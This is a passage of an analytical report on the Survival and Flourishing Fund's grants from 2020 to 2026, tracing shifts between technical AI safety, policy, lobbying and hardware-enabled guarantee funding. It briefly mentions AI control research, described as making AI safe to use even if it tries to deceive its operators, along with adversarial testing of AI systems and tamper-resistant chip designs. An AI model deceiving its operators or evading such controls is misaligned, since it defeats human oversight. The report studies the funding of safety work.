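Several of the gaps were in policy, and SFF's grants fit them fairly well. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation received $3.2 million in 2024, more than a third of the round's policy money. Rationalist organisations faced similar gaps, but the share for community institutions fell to 10%. Evidently, a gap left by another donor wasn't enough to attract a grant unless the Recommenders also wanted to fill it or thought that nobody else would.

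In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applications as a Recommender in 2021 but finding plenty in 2024. The shortage he describes may partly explain why $2.8 million went to two regranting funds in 2021, since a Recommender who sees few good projects can give the money to someone who may find some later.

The swing back to technical work in 2026 looks at first like Moskovitz's doing, because he was the new donor. Separating the two donors' money shows that Tallinn's own giving changed just as much (in millions of dollars):

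| Category | Tallinn, 2025 | Tallinn, 2026 | Moskovitz, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 10.5 | 17.6 | 13.1 |
| Policy | 17.6 | 11.3 | 7.2 |
| Community | 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Other causes | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Mixed-risk | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Tallinn gave almost the same total in both years but moved more than $6 million out of policy and about $7 million into technical research. Moskovitz may have funded some policy work that Tallinn would otherwise have paid for, but Moskovitz gave even more to technical groups, where Tallinn's giving rose.

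Changes in who received grants probably matter more. MIRI, the AI Policy Institute, RAND and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm together received $5 million in 2025 and have no entries for 2026. Some may not have applied, and others may have had trouble getting into the round if Habryka is right that SFF halted Speculation Grants to advocacy organisations partway through 2026.

Moskovitz's grants also went to several kinds of work that Todd listed as gaps. His recipients included Lightcone Infrastructure and the Foundation for American Innovation, so he was using SFF to fund work that his own foundation had stopped supporting by 2024.

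Funding for causes other than AI rose to $7.4 million in 2026, nearly two-thirds of it from Moskovitz. That figure will grow when SFF adds the three theme rounds. If those rounds stay within their estimates, other causes will make up 19% to 26% of the year's money. SFF also lets Speculators move an application into a theme round if they think it has a better chance there, so the Main Round may have lost some non-AI projects it would otherwise have funded.

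### How much the sorting matters

Classifying either of two organisations differently would noticeably change the 2025 result. Counting MIRI as technical would cut policy's share from 51% to 46%, while counting Palisade Research as policy would raise it to 54%. There is a decent case for counting Palisade as policy, because it runs its experiments on AI systems partly to warn the public and politicians. Policy stays well ahead of technical research either way. In 2026, moving Palisade to policy would lower technical research's share from 49% to 46% and raise policy's from 29% to 32%, leaving technical research clearly ahead.

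Matching pledges have a larger effect. In 2025 they made up 42% of the technical money, 24% of the policy money and none of the money for causes other than AI. If no recipient had earned its pledge, technical research would have received 24% of the round, policy 53% and other causes 14%. At least one recipient, MIRI, earned its whole pledge, but the table probably still overstates technical research's share of the money that recipients actually got.

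An outside count for 2025 gives a similar picture. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a forum post by JuanGarcia, assigns each of 89 recommended organisations to one or two causes after a look at its website. For each cause, the minimum includes only organisations he was confident belonged there. The maximum adds the full grants of those that might. He then takes the average of the two:

| Cause | Minimum | Maximum | Average |
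|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2 million | $30.6 million | $29.4 million (86%) |
| Biosecurity | $2.3 million | $2.9 million | $2.6 million (7%) |
| Other global catastrophes | $30,000 | $292,000 | $161,000 |
| Various | $1.3 million | $2.9 million | $2.1 million |

The two AI categories used here add up to 82%, compared with his 86%. The difference comes mostly from community institutions, which have no category in his scheme. They received $2.7 million, and fertility and longevity work received $0.9 million. Together these already exceed the maximum he gives for "various", so he must have counted some of the community institutions as AI. Counting all of them as AI would bring the AI share to 90%.

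JuanGarcia has written fundraising appeals for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which plans for food shortages after a nuclear war or similar catastrophe. SFF's support for the alliance fell from $1.16 million in 2023-H1 to $30,000 in 2025. He therefore has a personal reason to care about funding shifting from other risks to AI, though his method is open and his totals are easy to check.

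His impression is that AI used to be the largest cause without receiving more than half of the money, and that 2024 and 2025 marked a shift. He is right about the shift, since AI technical and policy work together rose from 65% in 2023 to 82% in 2024, the largest jump in any year since 2020. But AI passed half of the money earlier than he suggests, rising from 47% in 2021 to 56% in 2022.

Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives a rougher estimate of SFF's AI safety spending in 2022, about $7 million. That is close to the table's $7.8 million for technical work and well below the $10.2 million for technical and policy work combined, so he probably used a narrower definition.

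### Why mixed-risk institutes faded

Mixed-risk institutes received 30% of the money in 2020 and nothing in 2025. Their largest yearly total was $1.6 million, in 2020. SFF's rounds grew more than tenfold between 2020 and 2026, so the institutes' share would have fallen sharply even if they had kept receiving that amount each year.

The largest recipients also dropped off the list for reasons specific to them. The Future of Life Institute accounted for nearly a third of the 2020 money. It received a cryptocurrency donation worth about $665 million in 2021 and hasn't appeared as a recipient since, although it came back as a Funder. The Future of Humanity Institute's last grants date from the first half of 2021. Oxford had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and closed it in 2024.

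Some of the people and projects continued under new names, mostly with a narrower focus on AI. SFF listed the Centre for the Governance of AI as part of the Future of Humanity Institute in the first half of 2021 and as a separate recipient in the second half. The centre has since received $2.3 million, all under policy. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative had a mixed-risk grant in 2021, and the training programme for alignment researchers that grew out of it counts as technical. SFF funded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge until 2021. Its next grant for similar work at the university, $280,000 in 2024, was for a programme specifically on AI.

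The size of the decline in the mixed-risk institutes' share depends heavily on how the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is classified. This report counts it as policy, but it works on both AI and biological risks. It has received $6.4 million over the years, more than all the mixed-risk institutes combined. Counting it as one of them would raise their share from 6% to 15% in 2021 and from 3% to 8% in 2024, and the decline would look much more gradual. Policy's rise would look steeper, from 9% in 2021 to 49% in 2025.

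JuanGarcia also seems to have found the Centre hard to classify, and probably listed it under both AI and biosecurity. His maximum for biosecurity is $625,000 above his minimum, which equals the Centre's 2025 grant plus the $60,000 for Panoplia Laboratories.

The small recovery in 2026 comes from grants to two recipients, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory. Moskovitz provided almost three-quarters of the $878,000 they received.

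### What the tracks funded

SFF's tracks don't correspond to these categories. In 2025 the Freedom track's three Recommenders directed $13.99 million, when SFF had expected at most $4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund breaks down each recommendation by track, which makes it possible to see what they and the others chose (in millions of dollars):

| Recommenders, 2025 | Technical | Policy | Community | Other causes |
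|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main track | 3.10 | 6.90 | 2.20 | 2.78 |
| Freedom track | 5.22 | 7.61 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Fairness track | 0.53 | 1.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | 1.66 | 1.78 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Freedom Recommenders put 92% of their money into AI, compared with 67% for Main track Recommenders. The Main track, whose Recommenders had no special theme, provided about four-fifths of the money for community institutions and for other causes. The Freedom track's overspending explains very little of policy's large share in 2025. If the three Freedom Recommenders had directed only $4 million, divided in the same proportions, the round would have totaled about $24 million and policy would still have received 50% of it.

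The Freedom Recommenders supplied $1.56 million of MIRI's $1.61 million and nearly all of PIBBSS's $1 million. Neither organisation has an obvious connection with the track's theme, so Tallinn was in effect trusting the three recommenders' general judgement about AI.

The Fairness track stayed small, but in its first year it funded recipients that SFF would otherwise have missed. According to SFF's 2024 results, 64% of the track's money went to seven recipients that no other Recommender funded, several of them university labs. In 2025, only three such recipients received money from the track, and their share was 28%. The track's largest grant that year went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which SFF had been funding since 2021.

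## Grants for technical AI safety research

SFF's rounds in 2020 listed $1.96 million for technical AI safety, all of which went to three organisations. In 2026 the total was $30.7 million, and the two largest grants went to organisations that had never appeared on SFF's list before.

Twelve recipients have each received or been promised more than $2 million for technical work, together making up 52% of the $79.5 million in this category. The amounts below are sums of the entries on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's home page, in thousands of dollars. They include matching pledges in full and exclude the 2024 hardware round and Initiative Committee grants.

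| Recipient | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | – | – | 524 | 3,555 | 383 | 919 | 875 | 6,256 |
| METR | – | – | – | 3,247 | 204 | 548 | 2,201 | 6,200 |
| Palisade Research | – | – | – | 370 | 586 | 1,133 | 1,842 | 3,931 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | – | 1,218 | – | 1,327 | – | 200 | 362 | 3,107 |
| Oath Technologies | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2,975 | 2,975 |
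| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 779 | 1,396 | 168 | 631 | – | – | – | 2,974 |
| Topos Institute | 295 | 450 | 1,050 | 73 | 213 | 220 | 643 | 2,944 |
| Center for AI Safety | – | – | – | 931 | 1,146 | 289 | 492 | 2,858 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems | – | – | 425 | 58 | 64 | 706 | 1,580 | 2,833 |
| Atlas Computing | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2,776 | 2,776 |
| Alignment Research Center | – | – | 2,179 | – | 197 | – | – | 2,376 |
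| Redwood Research | – | – | 1,274 | 1,098 | – | – | – | 2,372 |

METR received its 2023 grant when it was still the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team. The row for the Center for Human-Compatible AI includes funding for Andrew Critch's research there and the money BERI received for its collaboration with the centre.

### University and theory groups

The largest technical recipient in 2020 was MIRI, then still a mathematical research group, with $883,000. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on AI systems that learn what people want instead of following a fixed objective, received $779,000. The third largest was the Topos Institute, with $295,000. Topos uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, to model complicated systems.

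Universities did best in 2021. David Krueger's group at Cambridge, which studied how AI systems can learn the wrong goals in training, received $1 million. Critch received $898,000, and the BERI collaboration received $498,000. Together they received 44% of the year's funding for technical safety research. The largest grant, $1.2 million, went to the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned about conflict between AI systems and the suffering it could cause.

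Most of these groups then appeared on the list less often or not at all. Krueger's group has no later entry, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI has none after 2023-H1. MIRI received nothing from 2021 to 2023 and only $54,000 in 2024, before it returned to the list as a campaigning organisation.

Universities still receive grants, but these are usually smaller and often come from different Recommenders. For example, the Fairness track provided the full $365,000 for Emma Pierson's work at Berkeley in 2024 and the full $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell in 2025. Neither grant would have been likely in 2021, when SFF had no Fairness track.

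### The independent laboratories

Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and FAR AI received about half of the money for technical research in 2022 and 2023. All three were founded in 2021 or 2022, so earlier rounds had fewer organisations of this kind to fund.

Redwood received $1.27 million in 2022-H1 and $1.10 million in 2023-H1. It is now best known for work on AI control, which means finding ways to use an AI system safely even if the system is trying to deceive its operators.

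The Alignment Research Center, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, received $2.18 million for general support in 2022-H2. This could have paid for its theoretical research or for its team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. It received another $3.25 million in 2023-H1, only for the testing team.

FAR AI looks for weaknesses in AI systems. For example, its researchers helped show that a fairly weak opponent could beat Go programs that outplay every human. FAR AI received $524,000 in 2022-H2, when it was called the Fund for Alignment Research, and two grants totaling $3.09 million in 2023-H1.

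The testing team and FAR AI together received nearly a third of the 2023-H1 round. Without their grants, technical research would have had 39% of the money instead of 58%. With Redwood and the Center on Long-Term Risk, they received $8.8 million, three-quarters of the round's funding for technical research.

This concentration explains most of the $8.4 million fall in technical funding between 2023 and 2024. Grants to the three laboratories, including the testing team, fell by $7.1 million, about 85% of the decline. Grants to everybody else fell by only about $1.3 million, so SFF's Recommenders may not have lost interest in technical research as a whole.

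Redwood has had no grant from an SFF round since 2023-H1. The Alignment Research Center received $197,000 in 2024 and nothing after that.

METR's grants fell from $3.25 million in 2023 to $204,000 in 2024, then rose to $548,000 in 2025 and $2.2 million in 2026. Its support is still weaker than in 2023. Its share of the round dropped from 16% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2026, and while the 2023 grant had no conditions, all but $775,000 of the 2026 grant is a matching pledge.

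FAR AI's grants have been steadier, at $919,000 in 2025 and $875,000 in 2026. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's breakdown of the 2025 round, $676,000 came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages everybody's values, and $243,000 from the twelve human Recommenders combined. No other organisation got as much from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. Many Recommenders seem to have thought FAR AI fairly good but few seem to have put it first, and without the Synthetic Mean Recommender the S-process would put such an organisation at a disadvantage. The human Recommenders might have given FAR AI somewhat more if the Synthetic Mean Recommender had not already funded it.

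Alignment of Complex Systems, a Prague group that studies interactions among many AI systems and people, received $706,000 that year, including $689,000 from the Freedom Recommenders. Its grant more than doubled to $1.58 million in 2026.

Two other testing groups received smaller amounts. Apollo Research was listed for $643,000 in 2023-H2, then received $251,000 in 2024 and $315,000 in 2026. Poseidon Research, a newcomer, received $675,000 in 2026.

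### Training researchers

MATS, a programme that grew out of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. SFF lists $442,000 for it in 2023, including $97,000 for its London branch, then $639,000 in 2024 and $289,000 in 2025. Speculation Grants in 2023 add about $540,000 to the listed total. MATS has no entry for 2026.

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, received $186,000 in 2023, $1.01 million in 2025 and $564,000 in 2026. Only $102,000 of the $1.58 million from the last two rounds was unconditional. AI Safety Camp received $130,000 in 2021, $200,000 in 2025 and $255,000 in 2026.

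The three programmes have similar aims but depended on different Recommenders. All the grant money for MATS came from the Main track in both 2024 and 2025. In 2025, the Freedom Recommenders provided all of AI Safety Camp's grant and 99% of PIBBSS's. A training programme's grant therefore reflects who was on the panel that year at least as much as how well the programme was doing.

The three received 14% of the funding for technical safety research in 2025 and under 3% in 2026. Grants to other organisations that bring people into the field offset part of the drop. The Singapore AI Safety Hub's grant rose from $336,000 to $970,000, and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which supports students and early-career researchers, received $496,000.

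Arkose, an earlier effort to attract experienced machine-learning researchers to AI safety, received one large grant of $683,000 in 2023-H1 and has not been on the list of recipients since.

### Small theory projects

SFF has continued to fund mathematical work on AI safety, though mostly by people outside universities. Topos is the only technical recipient with a listed grant in every year from 2020 to 2026. It received the most in 2022, just over $1 million. The Initiative Committee added $400,000 in 2024, most of it for CatColab, software for building models together.

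Timaeus studies how abilities and goals develop in AI systems during training, drawing on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how such systems learn. It received between $276,000 and $455,000 a year from 2023 to 2025, then $829,000 in 2026. Simplex, which studies how AI systems represent the world internally, received $74,000 in 2024 and $647,000 in 2026.

Dovetail's first grant was for $1.02 million. Dovetail works on agent foundations, the attempt to define mathematically what it means for something to have goals and act on them. MIRI, which once led this research, was the payee for the $500,000 that the Eisenstat Research Program received in 2026 and for half of the program's $593,000 in 2025.

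Some grants support one or two researchers. In 2025, John Wentworth received $258,000 and David Lorell $230,000, and Lightcone Infrastructure handled the money for both. Other small recipients include the Agent Foundations Field Network, which received $244,000 in 2025 and $203,000 in 2026, and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which received $140,000 in 2025.

Dovetail, Timaeus, Simplex, Topos, the Eisenstat program, James Payor, the Agent Foundations Field Network and the conference organiser Iliad received $4.2 million in 2026. Moskovitz gave 61% of it, compared with 43% of the funding for technical research as a whole. Outsiders can't easily judge whether any of this mathematics will help with real AI systems, so a donor has to rely mostly on the opinions of the few people who can follow it.

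### Chips that enforce rules

The 2024 hardware round was the only SFF round to pay for a specific invention, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). These would let the owner of an AI chip prove to outsiders that the chip is following agreed rules, and would stop the chip from breaking them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) divides the mechanism into a guarantee processor, which checks the rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the equipment from tampering.

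Suppose several countries agree to limit the amount of computing that anyone may use to train a single AI system. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) describes how the chips would enforce this:

1. The countries approve the limit through a cryptographically secure process, so that none of them can change it alone, and broadcast it to the chips.
2. Every instruction has to pass through the guarantee processor before the main part of the chip can run it.
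3. The guarantee processor checks whether the computation complies with the limit and blocks it if it doesn't.
4. If someone tries to get around the check by opening or altering the device, sensors detect the attempt and disable the chip. A separate power source keeps the protection working when the chip is unplugged.

The design is "flexible" because the countries could later swap the limit for another rule without replacing the chips. For example, they might require a licence for very large computations or build a standard safety test into the training process.

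Privacy is a large part of the mechanisms' appeal. The chip receives rules but sends back no data unless its owner has reviewed it and agreed to share it. SFF hoped this would make chip registries, location tracking and human inspections unnecessary. The mechanisms would go only into powerful chips in data centres, not into personal computers.

SFF thought it would be enough for the protection to make attacks expensive and unreliable, even if some succeeded, because training a leading AI system takes tens of thousands of chips. If half of all attempts destroyed the chip, an attacker who needed 20,000 working chips would have to buy and break into about 40,000. The argument is weaker for software attacks, because a single flaw could affect every chip at once.

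Critics can also object that a mechanism that lets governments agree on safety rules could let them impose other rules. SFF itself listed privacy, security and regulatory overreach as concerns any design would have to address, and it invited applications that challenged the idea's assumptions as well as ones that developed it.

### What the hardware round bought

SFF based the round on a proposal that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues made that August in *Interim Report* (2024). Nora Ammann was one of the report's four authors, and the contact address for applicants began with "nora", so she presumably helped run the round.

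SFF wanted documented prototypes within 12 months. Most components were at 2 to 4 on engineers' nine-point scale for technological maturity, between a concept and a laboratory test. The target was 6 or 7, a prototype that works in realistic conditions. The accompanying *Memo* (2024) likewise aimed for prototypes by the end of 2025. SFF was willing to pay extra for speed. By default, recipients had to publish their designs and software for public use, with exceptions for parts such as tamper sensors that would be less effective if attackers knew how they worked.

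The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists nine grants from this round:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 |
| Earendil, Security Layers Project | $778,000 |
| Earendil, Standards Infrastructure Project | $564,000 |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 |
| TamperSec | $461,000 |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 |
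| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 |
| Mila | $29,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 |

Three companies, Amodo Design, Earendil and TamperSec, received 74% of the $4.1 million. Groups at four universities received another 25%. The remaining $51,000 went to Mila and the Center for AI Safety. Mila also received $4 million from the Initiative Committee that year. Including the committee's $900,000 for prototypes, SFF's donors committed $5 million to flexHEGs in 2024.

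It isn't clear how much of the intended equipment exists. In April 2025, a few months after the grants, Petrie and Aarne (2025) were still setting out the options for modifying AI chips in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II*, written for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Of the three companies, only TamperSec has received an SFF grant since the hardware round. It received $598,000 in 2026 to protect AI hardware and the models stored on it. Amodo and Earendil may have finished their projects, found other customers or failed to persuade the Recommenders.

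Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2 million to $10 million for similar research, and SFF's round fell within that range. Longview also wanted enclosures that could be added to the many chips already in use. Its request included location verification, which SFF had hoped flexHEGs would make unnecessary.

Longview was also willing to fund a focused research organisation for flexHEGs. Such an organisation is a team set up, usually for a few years, to solve one technical problem that is too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a start-up. The Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends either such an organisation or a government programme like those of DARPA, the American military research agency. Both proposals suggest that the people closest to the subject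 thought a few separate grants would not be enough.

### The largest technical grants of 2026

In 2026 SFF's Recommenders put far more money into hardware and formal verification. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what it should. A programmer first writes a specification, an exact statement of the correct behaviour. For a program that sorts a list, the specification might be that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. A proof then shows that the program meets the specification for every possible list, including those nobody has tested.

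Proving that a program meets its specification used to be too laborious for most software. AI has made such proofs easier to produce and more useful. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* argues that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can check it. Writing the specification remains difficult, because a program can meet an incomplete specification and still do harm.

Atlas Computing, which received $2.78 million in 2026, began with this problem. According to Schmidt Sciences' profile of its founder, Evan Miyazono, Atlas is building an AI tool that writes and checks specifications. Atlas says it hopes to make formal methods cheap and easy enough that early users choose them over less predictable AI.

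Atlas Computing started in October 2023 with two people and nearly $1 million, mainly from SFF and the software company Protocol Labs. SFF's home page has no entry for Atlas before 2026, so SFF's early money may have been a Speculation Grant or one of the missing Lightspeed grants. The 2026 grant is almost three times what Atlas had raised at its launch.

It may also fund a rather different organisation. Miyazono (2026) wrote in *Atlas Computing updates* that Atlas was raising money to set up organisations that would work on neglected problems in AI. Its staff would start from a problem, work out what kind of organisation could solve it, then recruit people to run that organisation. Their first list of problems included cybersecurity, biosecurity and the theft of AI models. Atlas was also still doing verification work, including CSLib, a project to express all of undergraduate computer science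 in the proof language Lean.

Oath Technologies received even more, $2.98 million, 92% of it from Tallinn. SFF lists the purpose only as "general support". The payee is Convergent Research, a charity that sets up focused research organisations and is also the payee for Atlas. In an undated update, apparently from mid-2025, Atlas Computing announced that Miyazono had joined Convergent because his verification and hardware projects made more sense at that scale. Oath may be one of those projects, but the shared payee is weak evidence. If Oath does not do technical safety research, the category's share of the round falls from 49% to 44%.

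Trustless TEE received $1.17 million, with the PBS Foundation as the payee. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a processor that protects a computation even from the machine's owner. SFF had named TEEs in 2024 as a possible component of flexHEGs, but it didn't mention AI or describe the project in its entry for Trustless TEE.

Smaller grants went to similar work. Security Level 5, which shares its name with the highest level in RAND's framework for protecting AI models from theft, received $439,000. Ulyssean, a company that makes verification and security tools, received $338,000, up from $186,000 in 2025. Stanford received $75,000 for verification in Lean, more than half of it as a matching pledge.

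Including TamperSec and Payor's formal verification research, these recipients received $5.6 million, or 18% of the technical money. Adding Oath raises the total to $8.6 million, or 28%. Ulyssean and Payor were the only two of these recipients on the 2025 list, and they received less than 4% of that year's technical money.

Technical funding was less concentrated in the 2026 round than in 2023-H1. Eight grants of at least $1 million made up half of the technical money in 2026, while four organisations received three-quarters of it in 2023-H1. The eight grants went to Oath, Atlas, METR, the AI Alignment Foundation ($1.85 million), Palisade Research, Alignment of Complex Systems, Trustless TEE and Dovetail. Without Oath and Atlas, technical research would still have received 43% of the 2026 round, well above policy's share.

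## Grants for AI policy, advocacy and public communication

In 2020, policy work received $351,000 from SFF's rounds, 6% of the total. More than half of the policy money went to The Future Society, a think tank, and the rest went to AI Impacts, Modeling Cooperation and an academic conference on AI ethics. In 2025, policy work received $17.6 million, half of the total, shared among more than 30 recipients.

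Most recipients do one of four kinds of work: research on AI policy, advice to governments, lobbying and campaigning, or informing the public. The table lists the main recipients of each kind, which together received about two-thirds of the policy money. Amounts are in thousands of dollars and are sums of the entries on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's home page. They include matching pledges in full and exclude the Initiative Committee's grants.

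| Recipient | 2019–22 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research** | | | | | | |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | 10 | 253 | 219 | 719 | 1,601 | 2,802 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 861 | 121 | – | 756 | 826 | 2,564 |
| AI Impacts | 979 | 341 | – | – | 351 | 1,671 |
| The Future Society | 281 | 376 | 97 | 336 | 469 | 1,559 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | – | – | 183 | 572 | 475 | 1,230 |
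| RAND | – | – | – | 1,022 | – | 1,022 |
| **Advice to governments** | | | | | | |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 2,806 | 829 | 1,083 | 565 | 1,082 | 6,365 |
| Effective Institutions Project | – | – | 210 | 378 | 2,192 | 2,780 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | – | 189 | 518 | 777 | 1,039 | 2,523 |
| Simon Institute | 381 | – | 364 | 400 | 281 | 1,426 |
| **Lobbying and campaigning** | | | | | | |
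| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | – | 420 | 1,621 | 772 | – | 2,813 |
| AI Policy Institute | – | – | 142 | 1,635 | – | 1,777 |
| PauseAI Global | – | – | – | – | 1,497 | 1,497 |
| Encode | – | – | 50 | 516 | – | 566 |
| **Public communication** | | | | | | |
| AI Futures Project | – | – | 505 | 2,035 | 1,305 | 3,845 |
| Tarbell Center | – | – | 520 | 783 | 807 | 2,110 |
| MIRI, since 2025 | – | – | – | 1,607 | – | 1,607 |

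Groups that mainly lobby, campaign or inform the public received about 35% of the policy money in 2024, half in 2025, and about a fifth in 2026. Some groups are hard to classify. The Foundation for American Innovation, for instance, both publishes research and advises politicians.

### Research institutes and government advisers

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which advises the British government on extreme risks, is by far the largest policy recipient. It has had a grant every year since 2021, when it was listed as Alpenglow Group Limited and received half of that year's policy money.

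The centre's listed total of $6.4 million is too low. The list shows $829,000 for the second half of 2023, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's results for that round also include $226,500 from Lightspeed and a Speculation Grant that exceeded Tallinn's recommended share. With those, the centre received about $1.57 million that year and $7.1 million overall.

The Oxford China Policy Lab, which studies China's technology policy and relations with the West, had the steepest rise in funding among the research groups, from a first grant of $10,000 in 2022 to $1.6 million in 2026, including a pledge. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy probably grew out of an AI governance team at Rethink Priorities that received $402,000 in 2023. Rethink Priorities received the institute's grants until 2025, and the institute received them directly in 2026.

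GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should manage AI, has received grants less regularly, with none in 2022 or 2024. In 2025 the Main track's six Recommenders gave it nothing, and more than half of its $756,000 came from the Synthetic Mean Recommender, as did half of the Tarbell Center's grant. The Synthetic Mean Recommender gave nothing to MIRI or Encode, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's breakdown. Many members of the panel seem to have mildly supported research and journalism, while some of the campaigning groups depended on a few enthusiastic members.

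RAND received $1.02 million for its Technology and Security Policy Center, almost three-quarters of it from the Freedom Recommenders. RAND has advised the American government since the 1940s and is much larger than any other recipient in the table, so a million dollars from Tallinn presumably mattered less to it than it would to a smaller recipient such as the Oxford lab.

Some of these groups have another large donor, Coefficient Giving. A reader commenting on the forum post *Stop donating to AI safety research* names GovAI, the Tarbell Center and Oxford's AI governance initiative among the policy groups that received more than $1 million from Coefficient in 2025. The post's author replies that all the groups the reader named appear to be charities, and that the search had been for large grants to organisations with more freedom to lobby. If Coefficient makes few such grants, SFF's money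 for lobbying was probably harder to replace than its money for research.

### Lobbying and campaigning

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. It first appears on the list in 2023 with $420,000, but it kept the $600,000 it had already received as a Speculation Grant. In 2024 it received $1.62 million, the largest grant of that year's main round, and another $1 million from the Initiative Committee.

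Grants to the AI Policy Institute, known for its opinion polls on AI, rose from $142,000 in 2024 to $1.64 million in 2025. Those to Encode, which began as the youth movement Encode Justice, rose from $50,000 to $516,000. Two smaller lobbying groups each appear once: the Center for AI Policy, with $288,000 in 2024, and the Secure AI Project, with $383,000 in 2025. The Secure AI Project had also received $520,000 in Speculation Grants, more than the amount recommended in the round.

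In 2023, PauseAI received $20,000 from Lightspeed, which also gave $118,900 to two other projects promoting a moratorium on advanced AI. These grants were similar in size to those Lightspeed gave to individual researchers. SFF's own rounds listed no recipient called PauseAI until 2026, when PauseAI Global received $1.5 million and its German branch $38,000.

Two other groups, the American charity Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the Dutch foundation Legal Safety Lab, work through the law. Together they received $251,000 in 2025 and $1.78 million in 2026. They probably have a common origin, since the American group was the Dutch one's payee in 2024. Lightspeed gave $404,200 in 2023 to a similar project on AI safety litigation.

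### What a charity may spend on lobbying

Most recipients on SFF's list are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, or projects that such a charity hosts. These charities can't support or oppose candidates for office. They can do a limited amount of lobbying, which in tax law means trying to influence specific legislation.

By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what a charity does, which is a vague limit. A charity can instead choose a numerical test, which lets it spend on lobbying 20% of its first $500,000 of annual charitable spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A charity that spends $5 million a year can use up to $400,000 for lobbying. No more than a quarter of that, $100,000, can be spent on asking the public to press legislators.

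Much policy work falls outside these limits. Non-partisan research usually doesn't count as lobbying, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill. Lawsuits don't count either, and general public campaigns don't unless they take a side on specific legislation. GovAI can publish papers, Legal Advocates can file lawsuits and MIRI can promote a book about the dangers of superintelligence without using much of their lobbying allowance.

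An organisation that mainly wants to pass or block bills needs a different legal form, usually the "social welfare organisation" of section 501(c)(4). It can lobby for its cause without limit and support candidates, provided that supporting candidates isn't its main activity. Donors can't deduct gifts to it as charitable donations. Bridgespan's *Using All the Tools in the Toolkit*, a guide for philanthropists, explains that funding this kind of work may mean looking beyond the charities most donors know. The Center for AI Safety set up its Action Fund as a 501(c)(4).

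SFF's donor-advised fund is held by a public charity, which can easily pay other charities. When it pays a social welfare organisation, it has to make sure that the money goes only to charitable purposes, which makes these grants poorly suited to hiring lobbyists.

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) is a company, so these tax rules don't bind it. The 2023-H2 results have a separate column for Tallinn's money that went through SFC. It lists amounts for only two recipients, Apollo Research and the Action Fund, and neither has a receiving charity. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says in its general FAQ that SFC makes grants to companies, but doesn't mention lobbying groups. It is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, that SFC paid the Action Fund because of the tax rules.

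Other campaign groups received their grants through charities. The Hack Foundation was the payee for the AI Policy Institute, and the March On Foundation was the payee for Encode in 2024. The charities' limits on lobbying still apply to this money.

Tallinn's nationality also restricts his political giving. American law bars foreign citizens who aren't permanent residents from funding election campaigns, though they may fund lobbying on issues. Foreign funding of advocacy groups is also politically sensitive. For example, the House Ways and Means Committee's *Request for Information on Political Activities of 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) Organizations* (2023) cites a press report about the political giving of Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire. Moskovitz, who is American, has more freedom in political giving.

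### Public communication and MIRI's change of strategy

The AI Futures Project received the largest grant of the 2025 round, $2.04 million. Led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, it is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, before the round ended, and drew a lot of attention. In 2024, the Freedom Recommenders provided most of the project's $505,000. In 2025, three-quarters of its money came from the Main track, so a wider group had evidently noticed the project.

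The Tarbell Center trains and places journalists who cover AI. It has had the steadiest funding of the communication groups, and its $807,000 grant for 2026 has no matching condition. The Civic AI Security Program, which builds demonstrations to show officials and the public what AI can do, received $600,000 in 2025 and $250,000 in 2026. The Center for Humane Technology, which became known for criticising social media, received $468,000 in 2025.

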